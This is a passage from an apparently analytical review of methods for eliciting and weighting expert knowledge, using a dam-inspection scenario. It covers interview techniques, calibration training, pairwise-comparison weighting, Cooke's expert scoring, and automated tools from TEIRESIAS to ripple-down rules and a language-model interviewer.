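| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 |

In the interviews, the experts described 20 of the 46 steps before the interviewer began prompting them and 31 afterwards. Prompting brought out steps that free description had missed, but an expert's account still lacked about a third of the list.

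*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* repeats the general claim that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70 percent of the critical decisions in a task. Both surgeon studies fit that figure, but the second study's result is based on three people and five decisions. The paper also reports that prompting produced 22 percent more steps. This is a rise of 22 percentage points, from 44 to 66 percent of the list, and an increase of more than half over what the surgeons had described unprompted.

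The reference list also affects these figures. If one surgeon does something that another considers unnecessary, the second appears to have forgotten it, which makes omissions look more common. A step that no surgeon mentioned is missing from the list, which makes omissions look rarer. Surgeons teaching a class may also skip what they expect the students to know or to see for themselves. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, an earlier study of colonoscopy by Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, found similar gaps, with three surgeons explaining between 26 and 50 percent of the steps. So large a difference on the same procedure suggests that teaching habits play some part.

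Chao and Salvendy (1994) used a better measure, comparing what experts said with what they had done. They recorded six expert programmers finding and fixing faults in software, then had each one explain the procedure. The first two columns below show how much of the recorded activity the explanations covered. The last column shows what six explanations would cover together if each programmer's omissions were independent of the others'. For diagnosis, this is 1 − (1 − 0.41)⁶ ≈ 0.96.

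| Activity | One programmer | All six combined | Six with unrelated omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing the fault | 41% | 87% | 96% |
| Fixing it | 53% | 88% | 99% |
| Interpreting what they saw | 29% | 62% | 87% |

Adding experts helped a great deal, but each new one added less than the last. Even six experts fell short of the final column in every row, most of all in interpretation, so they probably tended to leave out the same things. A second inspector is therefore well worth an engineer's time, but a sixth may mostly repeat what the others have said. Interviews won't recover a step that every inspector performs without noticing, so the engineer would have to watch for it.

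Video cannot capture what a nurse notices when a baby looks wrong, so Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) compared nurses' accounts with the published literature. They used the critical decision method to interview experienced neonatal intensive care nurses about particular premature babies. When simply asked to describe such cases, the nurses tended to mention signs of infection in vague terms. The method's detailed questions produced specific cues. Of the 70 cues the nurses used to recognise infection, 25 appeared nowhere in the medical or nursing literature of the time.

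This is the best evidence that careful questioning can produce knowledge that is both new and useful to others, but it does not show how well each cue predicts infection. To measure that, someone would have to record the cues in many babies, including healthy ones, before the laboratory results came back. The ministry could do something similar with a cue such as a drain that stops running, which it can record at each of the two hundred dams long before any of them fails.

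### Which technique gets most

In *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues (1995) sorted elicitation techniques into three families: studying the expert's usual tasks, interviewing, and setting contrived tasks. They also reviewed the experiments that had compared the techniques.

Mike Burton, Shadbolt and their colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in the late 1980s, in domains such as rock classification. They compared structured interviews, thinking aloud, laddering and card sorting. To make the results comparable, they turned each transcript into if-then rules, counted the conditions in them and recorded how long everything took. Thinking aloud took the most time and yielded the least. Laddering and card sorting, the two contrived techniques, produced about as much as the interviews with less effort.

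Software researchers face a similar problem when they question future users about what a program should do, and they have reviewed many of the same experiments. In *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Card sorting and thinking aloud tended to do worse. They called these results preliminary because hardly anyone had repeated the experiments.

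The reviewers and Burton's group agree about thinking aloud but seem to disagree about card sorting. Part of the reason may be that some researchers count the total yield and others the yield per hour. Hoffman, for example, had proposed dividing the number of statements that the engineer did not already have from documents by the total minutes spent on preparation, questioning and analysis. If an interview with the inspector takes 480 minutes in all and gives 120 new statements, while a card sort takes 120 minutes and gives 60, the interview produces twice as many statements but the card sort produces twice as many per minute (0.5 against 0.25). The ministry should probably use the card sort if the inspector retires on Friday, but it would have time for both if she had two years left.

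Dieste and Juristo (2011) reviewed this literature again in *Systematic Review and Aggregation of Empirical Studies on Elicitation Techniques* and found 30 experiments that used 50 different measures of success between them. They could not combine the results in an ordinary meta-analysis. Because the measures varied so much, a ranking of techniques mostly reflects which measures each researcher chose.

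Thinking aloud, for example, does badly when researchers count rules, because an expert working on one case has no reason to state rules for others. A remark such as "Soft. But it rained on Tuesday" would add little to the count, yet it is the kind of remark that Ericsson and Simon had most reason to trust, and an interview might never have produced it. Any beginner's rules that an inspector recited in an office would count in full.

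Combining techniques has somewhat better support. Burge (1998), in *Knowledge Elicitation for Design Task Sequencing Knowledge*, built a web-based system that asked designers for the steps in a design task and their order, then had them sort the steps as cards. The two techniques together revealed more alternative orders than direct questions alone. But the designers did the sorting second, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the same task for longer. Ruling that out would require a control group that answered the direct questions twice.

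### Whether the extra knowledge improves decisions

A longer list of rules is useful only if it helps someone make better decisions. The most direct test is to give one person's words to another and see whether they lead to the same decisions. Ericsson and Simon describe such an experiment by Wilson (not Nisbett's co-author). People learned to sort items into a category and wrote down their rules as they went. A week later, each learner's written rules were used to sort the items again, both by the learner and by strangers. The learners' new sorting agreed more closely with the strangers' than with their own original sorting, so they had known something that they had not written down. All the sortings were still quite similar, which means that the missing knowledge affected only a minority of decisions.

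This test would suit the ministry. The engineer could give a junior colleague the rules from the interviews, have him put thirty dams into repair classes, and compare his classes with the inspector's. The engineer would learn which omissions change the repair list and which only shorten the knowledge base. PUFF's trial on 150 new cases was a test of this kind, but it did not compare questioning methods.

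Medical teachers have come closest to making that comparison. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to two courses on the airway operation. Those on the course that drew on cognitive task analysis scored 17.75 out of 19 on a performance checklist, compared with 15.14 for those on the usual course. This result is far more informative than a count of statements, though it is not quite a test of whether patients would do better, because people score well on a checklist by following the steps they were taught.

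Findings in the wider literature are similar. According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a meta-analysis of teaching based on cognitive task analysis found an average effect of 0.871 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner taught this way did better than about four-fifths of the comparison group. Some individual studies provide much weaker evidence. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* includes five that found trainees knew more after such a course but had no comparison group, so the gains may be no greater than those from any other course.

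Designers had usually reorganised the material as well, so the courses differed in more than what the experts had said. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* examined the lessons from one experiment to separate the two influences. The more specific information obtained through cognitive task analysis explained significantly more of the difference than the designers' choices about presentation. This suggests that the questioning itself matters, although the evidence comes from a single experiment with human learners, who can fill small gaps with common sense. A program working from the same steps cannot, so an omission that a trainee surgeon would hardly notice might lead it to send a repair crew to the wrong dam.

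### Advice that holds up

Some advice about technique has good enough support for the ministry to act on. The engineer should ask about particular cases and prompt for details, because experts who describe a task freely leave out a large share of it. He should also question at least one other inspector, and treat an inspector's reasons as less reliable than her account of what she noticed.

Researchers have not established that each technique elicits its own kind of knowledge, though the claim is plausible. They would need to show that a card sort brings out something that another hour of interviewing would not. The evidence for a general ranking of techniques is weaker still, so an engineer who is good at interviewing has little reason to switch to laddering just because it performed best in an experiment on rocks.

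## Whether training improves experts' judgements

Better questioning gets more information from an inspector, but it may still be wrong. Training could stop her misreading the question, reduce a bias such as overconfidence, or bring her answers closer to the truth. It may have one of these effects without the others. For example, if she learns to subtract ten percentage points from every probability, she may become less overconfident but no better at telling dangerous dams from sound ones.

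### Misread questions

The Kyiv group expects coached experts to make fewer mistakes in entering their answers. There is hardly any direct evidence on this, but people in experiments on other topics do sometimes misread questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, gave 37 people 500 general-knowledge questions. In 111 of these, people had to say which of two cities was farther from a third. Two people apparently picked the nearer city. One of them, who had already had several training sessions in probability judgement, got only 8 percent of these questions right.

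The training covered how confident to be in an answer, so it could hardly have prevented this mistake. But the two people were wrong most often on the easiest questions. Someone who gets nearly every easy question wrong probably knows the subject and has misunderstood the task, so a few practice comparisons with obvious answers would expose an inspector who reads the grid backwards.

Two people are too few to show how common such mistakes are. Testing whether a coaching session prevents them would require giving the session to a randomly chosen half of a group of experts and counting the reversed grids in each half.

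### Practice with feedback

There is much more evidence on overconfidence. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after every session. Participants learned a great deal, almost all of it from the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had a similar result. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had needed no training on some tasks.

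An inspector would therefore probably need only a morning to learn what the training can teach, though it is less clear what that is. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, thought that the trainees had probably learned simple adjustments to the numbers they reported, such as saying 80 percent when they felt like saying 90. Such an adjustment works only while the questions stay about as hard as those used in training.

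The 500-question experiment gives some support to this suspicion. It compared untrained people with people who had taken the training three months to a year earlier, and with eight researchers who knew the literature on overconfidence. The results exclude the two people who misread the question.

| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Researchers (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
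| Confidence minus right answers, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error (0 is perfect) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The researchers knew that people are usually overconfident, and all eight overcorrected. The trained group had the smallest calibration error, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned that this might be luck, because the test happened to be about as hard as the training. The last row shows the rise in people's confidence from the hard to the easy questions, divided by the rise in their accuracy. The trained group did no better than the untrained one on this measure.

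Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found a similar pattern among 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. The course taught them to start with very wide ranges, and to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why. It also taught a test in which the analyst chooses between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays out with a probability equal to her stated confidence. If she prefers the wheel, she lowers her stated confidence.

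Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about city populations and gave 90 percent ranges for 20 others. Their ranges had been much too narrow, and the course improved them a lot (by 1.17 standard deviations). They had been underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made this worse (by 0.37 standard deviations).

Counting both overconfidence and underconfidence as errors, the analysts' average error across the two tasks fell from 33 points to 19. Their average bias fell from 21 points to 1, but this overstates the improvement because overconfidence on one task offsets underconfidence on the other. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

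The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking the test twice. Still, the course seems mainly to have made people less sure of everything. The engineer should therefore find out whether the inspector's ranges are too narrow or too wide before he trains her, for example by testing her on questions from the ministry's archive. If her ranges are already wide enough, a course like this could make her answers less useful.

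The inspector may need a different kind of lesson to tell the dams apart. Stone and Opel's *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (2000) compared feedback on people's own performance with feedback about the subject they were judging. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence, and subject feedback made people better at separating likely cases from unlikely ones, but neither did both. For the inspector, performance feedback would mean learning how often her "80 percent" answers were right, and subject feedback would mean studying how dams like hers had turned out.

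### An hour's training and four years of forecasts

The best evidence that training makes judgements more accurate comes from forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers to forecast events such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned new volunteers to training of less than an hour or to no training.

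They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome, then adds up the squares. Someone who gives 80 percent to an event that then happens scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst.

| Year | No training | Training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
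| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The gain from training appeared every year, on questions nobody could have looked up, but it was small. On a yes-or-no question, the second year's improvement is roughly the difference between giving a probability of 56 percent and one of 59 percent to the outcome that occurred. The first year had two versions of the training, which did about equally well.

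Some of the gain may have come from updating forecasts more often rather than from better first judgements. In the third year, trained forecasters averaged 4.3 forecasts per question and the others 1.9. Chang and colleagues could attribute part of the improvement to more frequent updating in two of the four years. An inspector who gives her probabilities in one afternoon would not get that part of the gain.

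The results also cover only people who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year, and from the second year many of them were veterans who had stayed in the same group. Among newcomers in the later years, the gains were 10, 3 and 7 percent, none statistically significant. The first year's result is still evidence that training helps, since everyone was new then and the difference was clear, but the later results make the size of the effect less certain for someone who has just finished the lesson.

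Using a comparison class, meaning how often similar events had happened before, stood out from the rest of the training. Forecasters tended to be more accurate when they said they had used one, but they chose when to do so and may have done it on easier questions. It is still sensible advice for the inspector, who could start from how many dams of the same age and type had needed emergency work before she considers what is special about Birk.

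*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports a smaller test in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football games. After less than half an hour of training on general questions, students' calibration and accuracy improved modestly. The researchers compared students with similar characteristics instead of assigning them to training at random, which makes the evidence weaker. Still, the two forecasting studies suggest that short training can improve forecasts of real events, and participants in both kept forecasting for weeks or months.

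### Teaching people about weights

Weights have their own biases, including **splitting bias**, where experts give a factor more weight when the form shows it in more detail. Suppose an inspector weights seepage, overtopping and sliding equally, so each gets a third. If the engineer replaces seepage with three signs of it (cloudy water, growing flow and lush grass) and she again weights every item equally, seepage gets three-fifths in total.

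Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training could prevent people from giving a subject more weight when it is divided into more parts. They used a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. Most of the university students avoided the bias, but nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave a subject grew in proportion to the number of parts it had.

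The students' results show that people can avoid the bias, but students and residents differ in many ways that could affect how they do the task. The residents' results are more worrying for the ministry. The residents knew the lake, much as an inspector knows her dams, and had a stake in the decision, but they still showed the bias after instruction.

An earlier paper by one of the same researchers, *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998), showed that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights, which favour whichever factor has the most parts. A group average can therefore suggest a splitting bias that its individual members do not show. The lake result does not depend on such an average, because nearly every resident showed the bias.

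Hämäläinen and Alaja discuss balanced hierarchies as a remedy, and the Kyiv group also recommends them. On this evidence, the engineer would do better to fix the hierarchy himself than to warn the inspector about it. He can also ask her for the weights twice, once with seepage as a single item and once with it split into parts, and show her any difference.

### Consistent answers

Coaching might also help experts contradict themselves less, which is easy to measure with the consistency ratio, but this matters only if more consistent answers are also better. Linares (2009) tested this in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, and *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries* describes the design. Eighteen graduate students ranked cars by comparing them in pairs. A program then removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking. Most of the students said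 the new ranking did not represent their preferences any better.

This result comes from a small group judging cars, but it is easy to understand. If an inspector's answers contradict each other, at least one has to change. The program can't determine which one she would take back, so it is better to ask her.

The Kyiv group has also run an experiment in which judgements could be checked against a right answer, which is not possible with preferences. In *Comparing Efficiency of Expert Data Aggregation Methods* (2019), Kadenko and Tsyganok had people compare seven figures by how much of each was coloured in, which the organiser could count in pixels. They combined 18 sets of answers in every possible group of three. The error in the resulting weights averaged about 13 percent, ranging from about 2 percent in the best group to 38 percent in the worst.

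Kadenko and Tsyganok compared two ways of combining the answers. One weighted all answers equally, and the other gave more weight to answers that were consistent and agreed with the rest. The second was no more accurate, with an average error of 13.0 percent against 12.7 percent for the first. They explain that when most of the comparisons are wrong but agree with one another, the result shifts towards those wrong comparisons.

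Tsyganok, Olenko and colleagues (2024), in *Determining adequate consistency levels for aggregation of expert estimates*, use simulated answers to work out how consistent an expert must be for a given accuracy. Keeping the weights within 10 percent requires a score of 0.94 on their index, where 1 is perfect consistency, while a 50 percent margin requires only 0.76. A score below the required level is a good reason to go back to the inspector. Her answers may still be inaccurate if she scores above it, just as the reversed grid had a good consistency ratio that did not show it was accurate.

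The coloured figures would be a good way to test coaching. The organiser could coach half the participants, let all of them compare the figures, and see which half's judgements came closer to the pixel counts.

### The order of the comparisons

An engineer who can't train his experts may still get better answers by changing the form. In the Kyiv group's trial with 77 people, Andriichuk and colleagues found that 43 preferred the result from the suggested order (most distant pairs first), 13 the one from a random order and 21 the one from the reverse of the suggested order. (*Reducing the Number of Expert Pair-wise Comparisons During Decision Support Using AHP* (2020) gives the last two as 26 and 18 percent, but those are the shares of people who ranked the suggested order's result second and third. The correct figures are 17 and 27 percent.)

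The preference for the suggested order is clear. But if starting with distant pairs helps, the reversed order should have done worst, and it came second. The gap between it and the random order is small enough to be chance. No one checked the results against a known answer, because each person judged factors in a problem they had chosen themselves.

*Significance of the Order of Pairwise Comparisons in AHP* (2022) reports that people's answers were usually slightly more consistent when they made the comparisons in the suggested order. However, the group had found it hard to collect enough data for a statistically credible result.

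In August 2026 the group turned to simulation. Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk (2026), in *Stability of Ranking-Dependent Pair-Wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, compared three methods that use only some of the possible pairwise comparisons. The first compares every factor with the best and the worst, the second compares every factor with the best and the second best, and the third, the group's own, starts with the most distant pairs. With seven factors, each method used 11 comparisons.

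The program started from known weights, added errors to the comparisons and looked for the largest resulting error in the weights. The outcome depended mainly on where it put the errors. If experts judge distant pairs more accurately, then an error of 30 percent between neighbours in the ranking might shrink to 5 percent between the first and the seventh (30 divided by the distance of 6). These were the most stable methods in the examples with seven factors:

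| Assumed errors | Weights from 9 down to 1 | Weights from 4 down to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every pair | Best and second best | Best and second best |
| Somewhat smaller for distant pairs | Best and second best | Kyiv method |
| Much smaller for distant pairs | Kyiv method | Kyiv method |

Tsyganok and colleagues conclude from their simulations that their method performs better, but this holds only if distant pairs are easier to judge. They took that assumption from their earlier experiment, which measured people's preferences and consistency but not the size of their errors. They also cite a 1957 study of lengths, sounds and shapes, which suggests instead that errors are largest in the middle of the range. The coloured figures could also settle this question, because they would show directly which comparisons people get wrong.

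### Words and numbers

The Kyiv group also advises engineers to offer experts words instead of numbers, so that they do not have to learn a scale. But people read the same word very differently. In 1951 a US intelligence report described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, their figures ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

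When experts express importance in words, the result also depends on how the software processes those words. *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making* compares the ordinary analytic hierarchy process with a variant that multiplies where the original adds. Both attach verbal definitions to a numerical scale, but they give different results. An inspector's answer of "strongly more important" can therefore affect the model differently depending on the method used.

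A compromise is to show both. In the late 1990s Linda van der Gaag, Silja Renooij and colleagues needed a very large number of probabilities for a network on cancer of the oesophagus, and their two medical experts found the standard methods too slow. The researchers wrote each question out as a short text and put a scale beside it, with words on one side and numbers on the other:

| Word | Percent |
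|---|---|
| Certain | 100 |
| Probable | 85 |
| Expected | 75 |
| Fifty-fifty | 50 |
| Uncertain | 25 |
| Improbable | 15 |
| Impossible | 0 |

The experts marked a point on the line, and the work went much faster. In a first test on real patients, the network predicted the correct stage of the cancer for 85 percent of them. Nobody built a second network from numbers alone for comparison, so the test shows that such a scale can yield a useful model but not whether it gives better probabilities.

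For the inspector, the numbers beside the words matter most. If she marks "probable" on this scale, she can see that the model will use 85 percent and object if she meant 65. The engineer at Mountain Chute answered some questions in words such as "highly likely", so he depended more on how the analysts understood him. The Kyiv software shows a picture of the chosen ratio, which similarly lets experts check their comparisons of importance.

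### Scoring experts instead of training them

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft in the Netherlands, developed a method that does not depend on training. He mixes the questions that matter with test questions, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will, and gives more weight to the experts who do well on the test questions.

Suppose the ministry consults three inspectors and gives them ten questions from its archive, such as the highest flow at a certain drain in 2019. For each question, an inspector states a low figure that she thinks has a 5 percent chance of being too high, a middle figure (her median), and a high figure that has a 5 percent chance of being too low. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated inspector should find about nine answers inside her ranges, split evenly around the middle figures. With invented results:

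| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| First inspector | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| Second inspector | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| Third inspector | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0 |

The **calibration score** is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would stray at least this far from the expected pattern. For the second inspector, the analyst multiplies each count by the logarithm of the count divided by its expected value, adds these up and doubles the total:

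2 × (2 ln 4 + 3 ln ⅔ + 3 ln ⅔ + 2 ln 4) ≈ 6.2

A standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom) turns 6.2 into 0.10.

An inspector could include every correct answer by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also uses an **information score**, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen limit, here 0.05, get no weight. The third inspector gave the narrowest ranges but missed half the answers, so her calibration score is below the limit and she is excluded.

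Suppose the three experts estimate the chance of internal erosion at Birk as 10, 30 and 60 percent. A plain average gives 33 percent, while Cooke's weights give 0.81 × 10 + 0.19 × 30 ≈ 14 percent. The difference is large enough that the ministry needs to know whether it can trust the weights.

Scores on the questions used to set experts' weights can't show whether the weights work on other questions, so researchers have computed the weights from some of the questions with known answers and tested them on the rest. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 for 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time, and found that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in only nine, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that the test was unfair because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight for the test on that question.

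In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger test, which split the questions from newer studies in many different ways. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke was testing his own method, but a result that lopsided would be very unlikely if the weights made no difference.

A harder objection for the ministry is that the questions with known answers have to resemble the ones that matter. In the calibration experiments, skill often failed to carry over from one kind of question to another, even when both were about the same cities. An inspector who judges drain flows well may be poor at judging the chance that a dam will fail, and the archive can hardly be used to test that skill. With only ten questions, an inspector's score also depends a good deal on luck.

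The method doesn't work for weights that depend on what the ministry values, because there are no right answers to score them against. If the ministry has only one inspector, the engineer can't shift weight from her to anyone else, but he could still use her scores to check whether her ranges are too narrow and, if so, widen them before they go into the model.

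## Whether a human knowledge engineer is needed

Practice questions, test scores and clearer forms all add to the knowledge engineer's work. The ministry has to pay him, so it may reasonably ask whether the inspector could work directly with a program instead. Researchers have been building such programs since the 1970s and had automated some of the engineer's tasks long before language models existed.

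### What an outsider adds

D'Agapeyeff makes a good practical case for the engineer in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*. He worked at Expertech, a British software company with experience of about 2,000 knowledge bases. He writes that experts often leave out their most general rules because these seem too obvious, although the program's users may never have heard of them. The engineer therefore has to keep asking about obvious things without annoying the expert. On one project, an engineer learned that "blue widgets" existed from a chance remark late in the project.

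The engineer also has the formal skill to find one rule that covers several cases, whereas experts tend to supply a rule for each. Suppose the inspector gives separate rules for animal burrows, rotten tree roots and an abandoned pipe. He might suggest a single rule for anything that gives water a way through the dam. If she agrees, the model can also deal with an old cable duct, which she has never mentioned.

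D'Agapeyeff sold the software he was writing about, and he admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal. The studies of surgeons support part of his case, since prompting brought out steps that the surgeons had left out of their free descriptions. But they don't show that the prompts have to come from a person.

One argument against using a knowledge engineer is the labour involved. Davis (1979) estimated in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* that assembling a knowledge base by hand could take up to several person-years. The engineer may also misunderstand the expert, as happened with ONCOCIN, or put too much of his own thinking into the model, as the analysts at Mountain Chute suspected they had. D'Agapeyeff himself warns that an organisation new to this work cannot judge whether the engineer is doing it well. The expert can't catch the engineer's changes either if the rules are in a form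 she can't read.

### TEIRESIAS and the missing rule

Davis built TEIRESIAS to give an expert much of the help that a programmer would otherwise provide. In his demonstration, a doctor tries MYCIN on a patient with a blood infection. MYCIN lists *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as the likely organisms. The doctor replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and two others are missing. They then work backwards:

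1. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that produced *Pseudomonas*. One of its conditions is that the organism's family is unknown.
2. The doctor accepts the rule but says that MYCIN should have known the family, which is Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that could have identified the family, and marks the condition on which each one failed.
4. The doctor says that both were right to fail, so a rule must be missing.
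5. TEIRESIAS asks for a rule that would identify the family in this patient, and the doctor types one.

By the last step, the doctor is answering a very narrow question rather than discussing blood infections in general. Davis points out that the doctor may never have put this rule into words before.

The program then misread what he had typed, turning his two conditions into four, one of which limited the rule to infections caught in hospital. The doctor noticed and corrected the mistake. If he had approved the first version, the rule would not have applied to patients who fell ill at home. TEIRESIAS interpreted sentences largely word by word. A current language model would be much less likely to make this mistake, but somebody would still have to check its version.

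Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule from MYCIN, so the doctor was restoring knowledge the team already had. The demonstration shows how the method works, but not how often doctors could use it to add new knowledge.

Davis also assumed that the program's way of reasoning was sound and that only its knowledge needed repair. MYCIN's early formula for combining evidence was unsound, so a doctor tracing one of the resulting errors might have changed a correct rule to get the right answer.

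### Boose's automatic interview

An expert could use TEIRESIAS only once there were rules to correct. In the mid-1980s, John Boose, a researcher at Boeing, automated the earlier stage of producing the first rules. His Expertise Transfer System ran a repertory grid interview at the keyboard and turned the expert's ratings into rules she could test. Boose reported that an expert could have a first prototype in about two hours.

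Such a program could derive a sensible rule from the inspector's grid of five dams, linking cloudy seepage to worry. It could also derive a misleading rule linking daily visits to worry. The inspector can reject the second rule if she notices it, but a human engineer would probably have asked her about the visits first.

### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton, a computer scientist in Sydney, had helped to maintain an expert system for thyroid tests and knew how easily a change to one rule upset others. In 1990 he and Bob Jansen argued that experts justify their conclusions rather than report how they reached them, and that the justification depends on who is asking and what the alternatives are. Nisbett and Wilson had said something similar about people's reasons in general. Compton and Jansen used these justifications by having the expert explain only why the current case differs from another.

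In their method, **ripple-down rules**, the expert corrects a wrong answer by adding an exception to the rule that gave it. The program stores each rule together with the case that prompted it. Suppose the ministry's model begins with a single rule, prompted by Birk, that a dam with bad filters needs repair. Two more dams then arrive:

| Dam | Seepage | Filters | Gravel bank | Program's answer | Inspector's decision |
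|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birk | Cloudy | Bad | No | None yet | Repair |
| Elsdon | Clear | Bad | Yes | Repair | Wait |
| Hadley | Cloudy | Bad | Yes | Wait | Repair |

The program recommends "repair" for Elsdon, and the inspector disagrees. It shows her that Elsdon has clear water and a gravel bank, unlike Birk, the case the rule was based on. She picks the gravel bank, and the program adds it as an exception to the rule.

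That exception gives the wrong answer for Hadley, which has a gravel bank but cloudy water. This time the program compares Hadley with Elsdon, and the only difference is the water. The inspector picks it, and the rules become:

> IF the filters are bad, THEN repair (Birk)
>
> — EXCEPT IF there is a gravel bank, THEN wait (Elsdon)
>
> — — EXCEPT IF the water is also cloudy, THEN repair (Hadley)

The inspector never had to state a general policy on filters or look at the other rules. The rules still give the right answers for Birk and Elsdon, because each new condition is false for the case it was compared with. So an engineer doesn't have to rerun the old cases after every change, the way the MYCIN team did.

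The method does not stop her from choosing the wrong difference. If she had picked clear water as the reason Elsdon could wait, the program would have accepted it, because it checks only the stored cases and Birk would still have come out right. But Gorsley, which has clear water, bad filters and no gravel bank, would then have been told to wait as well, and she could have corrected that later only if she noticed it.

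### Nine months in a pathology laboratory

PEIRS, which added comments to laboratory reports at a Sydney hospital, is good evidence that an expert can add rules to a system without a knowledge engineer. In its first nine months of operation, it acquired more than 950 rules for thyroid tests, blood gases and other groups of tests. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his routine duties and needed no programming skills. Compton's group put the time at about three minutes per rule, so 950 rules would take about 48 hours, or a little over an hour a week.

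PUFF's lung specialist spent a similar amount of time, just under 50 hours, on only 55 rules. This comparison makes PEIRS look more efficient than it was, because an exception is much smaller than a general rule, and the expert may have to add the same exception in several branches. But PUFF also took up knowledge engineers' time, unlike the routine upkeep of PEIRS.

The method has since spread beyond one hospital. Beamtree (2023), which sells a commercial version called RippleDown, counted 185 knowledge bases in 12 laboratories, which processed over 7.5 million reports between April and September 2011. The software cleared 85.4 percent of the reports without human review. It holds back a report if it doesn't recognise the pattern of results, or if the pathologist who wrote the rules wanted someone to check such cases. The company's figure shows that laboratories rely on the method at a large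 scale, but not how many of the cleared reports were right.

Laboratories suit ripple-down rules unusually well because a pathologist sees a steady stream of reports and can judge each one from the numbers on the page. The ministry has two hundred dams and its inspector retires in two years, so she may get through only a few hundred cases. Like rule induction, ripple-down rules also depend on what someone has recorded, so the inspection form would need a box for noting that a drain has stopped running.

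### Language models that ask the questions

A language model can start an interview before there are any rules or boxes, and the expert can answer in her own words. Much of the work on such interviews comes from software engineering, where an analyst asks clients what a new program should do. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes OntoAgent, an interviewer built to find requirements that a client hasn't thought to mention.

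OntoAgent first uses descriptions of other websites to build an outline with three levels. The top level covers interaction, content and style, the second covers functions such as search, and the third covers details such as how to sort the results. During the interview, the program ranks the details it hasn't covered, asks about the most promising one, and drops a branch if the client says it isn't needed.

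The researchers tested it on 101 simulated clients, each with a written list of hidden requirements. If a client had ten, OntoAgent would find about seven, the best rival program about five, and the GPT-5.1 model without any special instructions about one. Splitting the results by subject shows where the advantage over the best rival came from:

| Share of hidden requirements found | Best rival | OntoAgent |
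|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 70% | 74% |
| Content | 65% | 64% |
| Style | 17% | 55% |

Nearly all of it came from asking about style, which the other programs mostly neglected. This suggests that a good outline can do part of what D'Agapeyeff's engineers did when they kept asking whether a list was complete. An outline drawn from other dam owners' reports would probably include animal burrows, so the inspector wouldn't have to bring them up, but unless somebody had already written about a drain that goes quiet, the outline wouldn't include one.

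A simulated client can state everything on its list, so the test involved no tacit knowledge. In a second test, six students played the managers of a hair salon and a ski resort, working from a page of instructions about their roles. They rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, against 5.11 for the highest-rated other program. Jin and colleagues compared OntoAgent only with other programs, so the ministry can't tell from the results how it would do against a human analyst.

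### Elenchus and the argumentative interviewer

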